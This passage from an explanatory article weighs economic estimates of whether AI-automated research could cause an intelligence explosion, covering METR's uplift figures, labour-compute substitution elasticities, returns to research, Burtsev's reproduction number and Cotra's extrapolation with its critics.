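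The result is much more sensitive to how much the extra code is worth. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per job when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to 4.4. With that figure, a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. If Claude's code is 1.5 times as long as a person's, and half of what remains after adjusting for length is nearly worthless, the eightfold rise falls to 2.7 and the simple formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

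Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to best advance research. The inference would be weaker if they code more because it has become fun or because managers notice merged code. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. The calculation leaves out AI help with work other than coding, and a 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because they also need chips for their experiments. Kwa cites a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and making it twice as fast would take an uplift of about 3.5.

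### Can research labour replace computing power?

Greenblatt's rule has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, and the pace of AI progress depends heavily on the true value. Better researchers might need fewer chips, because they choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Or they might soon have many good ideas waiting that only large experiments can test.

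Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by ten while the number of chips stays the same:

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times |
| 0 | None |

At 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. The formula then has the same form as Amdahl's law.

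*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This elasticity is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate came to 2.58. By this measure, labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

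The other estimate treats the number of near-frontier experiments as the input. As frontier models grow, an informative experiment needs more computing power, so experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which the two inputs are like left and right shoes.

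Both estimates use rough data from 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff numbers they used also include people who do no research.

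The choice between the two estimates matters because, with an elasticity below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed human staff could also have started the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

### Diminishing returns

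Even with enough computing power, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems could improve fast enough to compensate once they do all the research. It compares past growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort that produced it.

Suppose the total research to date doubles, and software improvements meanwhile let the same chips run four times as many AI researchers. Efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of research, so the return is 2. Progress speeds up because a return above 1 means the workforce has grown faster than the difficulty of the research. If the chips could run only 1.4 times as many AI researchers, the return would be 0.5, which is below 1, so progress would slow down.

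Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It also argues that more efficient software could shorten experiments and training runs.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of the return. Forethought's range is 1 to 4. Other central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), based on efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.4-fold.

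These figures may be too high, because staff were not the only growing input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that measures of research effort should include computing power, weighted by its share of spending. They cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research computing grew at that rate and made up half of research spending, Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 would fall to about 0.9.

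Tadepalli adds a second condition for the period before AI can do everything. AI systems that do research must get cheaper to run and take on new kinds of task, and do both fast enough. If they only get cheaper, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. If they only take on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1. The calculation treats AI as able to do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This is probably too generous for work like choosing research problems, where difficulty has little to do with length. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power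 needed for experiments and training.

Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration can sustain itself only if a one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below that threshold but apparently growing. The 9% is based on productivity gains that engineers reported, so it would be too high if engineers still overestimate their gains as they did in METR's first trial.

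Crossing the threshold might also produce only a brief speedup. If a low-level program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed. Once AI has exhausted gains like these, progress depends on the parts of model training that AI can't yet improve.

### The recursive reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to describe whether an outbreak grows: each case must lead to more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar number for AI research:

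R = χ × a / σ

- a is the recursive gain, or how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. (It is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, for which economists use the same letter.)

Suppose half of each gain gets through, so χ = 0.5, and σ = 2. If a = 3, then R = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If a = 6, R = 1.5. When the development cycle is the main source of delay, the model multiplies an extra improvement by roughly R in each cycle:

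| | Start | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| R = 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

A company can raise R without a more capable model. With a = 3, better testing and review that raised χ from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase R from 0.75 to 1.2.

In Burtsev's basic model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that R exceeds 1. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

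Two companies can also sustain an acceleration together that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each passes on 0.8 of an extra gain to its own next system and 0.3 to the other's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. If both start with a gain of 1, each has 1.1 after the next cycle, whereas a company on its own would have 0.8.

Burtsev acknowledges that existing evidence isn't enough to estimate χ, a and σ separately, and chose values to illustrate different outcomes. In the example, human-level AI arrives after 24 years without any feedback, a figure set to match a survey of experts. With a = 3 it takes 13 years, and with a = 15 it takes four and a half. The model is useful for working out what to measure, but its inputs are too uncertain to predict a date.

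The most direct way to measure a would be an experiment like the AIDE² ignition test, but with less noisy results.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, asking how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to add 5 points a year to some index. If total progress doubles from 10 points to 20 and computing power still adds 5, software must add 15, three times as much as before. Cotra puts the real figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty in METR's estimate.
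2. Finding software improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which they matter equally, and that experiment computing has grown no faster than before. The labour uplift then has to be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra concludes that the uplift today may be about 10.

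That is like every researcher doing ten days of work each day. Cotra notes that informal polls of Anthropic's staff, which METR largely discounted, gave a similar figure of about 12.

Squaring magnifies any error in METR's estimate. In the example above, a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, would mean software adds 8 points instead of 5, which implies a labour uplift of about 2.6. A speed-up of 3, the high end, would imply an uplift of 25. An uplift of 10 is therefore a rough midpoint in a wide range, even if all of Cotra's other assumptions hold.

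Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a large one-time increase in labour could also double the pace for a while, until research became harder. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that runaway growth in real systems usually meets limits and flattens into an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown when growth from automated AI research would level off.

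### Replies to the extrapolation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a conclusion similar to Cotra's. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers in 2027. Several of their methods give roughly that date, though an extrapolation of self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use METR's estimate or the staff polls.

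*I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training as the cause, but not faster growth in computing for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of computing for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more chips. This objection weakens the second step of Cotra's argument, although nobody has published figures showing that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips.

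Tadepalli also points out that, by Greenblatt's formula, a company whose AI made each researcher seven times as fast should prefer losing 91% of its experiment computing to losing the AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, the researchers worked at a different company, and people may be no better at answering this question than at estimating their own speed.

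In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought takes a position between these. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme bottleneck theory, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing power for training also grows faster. The findings don't test the more moderate possibility that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could still go either way".

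### Which quantities are known

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that companies would need to publish for a better estimate. Combined with what the other models require, the list looks like this:

| Quantity | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Share of research time that AI speeds up | Anthropic rated 378 categories of its work but published only totals |
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates for whole systems range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year, with poor data since 2024 |
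| Growth in research labour | Total staff grow two- to threefold a year, but the figures don't separate out researchers |
| Computing power used for experiments | A few estimates of its share, mostly for a single year |
| Computing power used to run AI researchers | None |
| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Two contradictory estimates |
| Effect of better AI on research productivity | About 9% per index point, based on reported uplift |
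| Fraction of each gain that reaches the next system | None |

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the growth in software efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an intelligence explosion, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a chip can do, which outsiders have to infer from the prices of a few open models. Anthropic has estimated how fast its own training methods are improving, but it redacted those estimates from METR's report.
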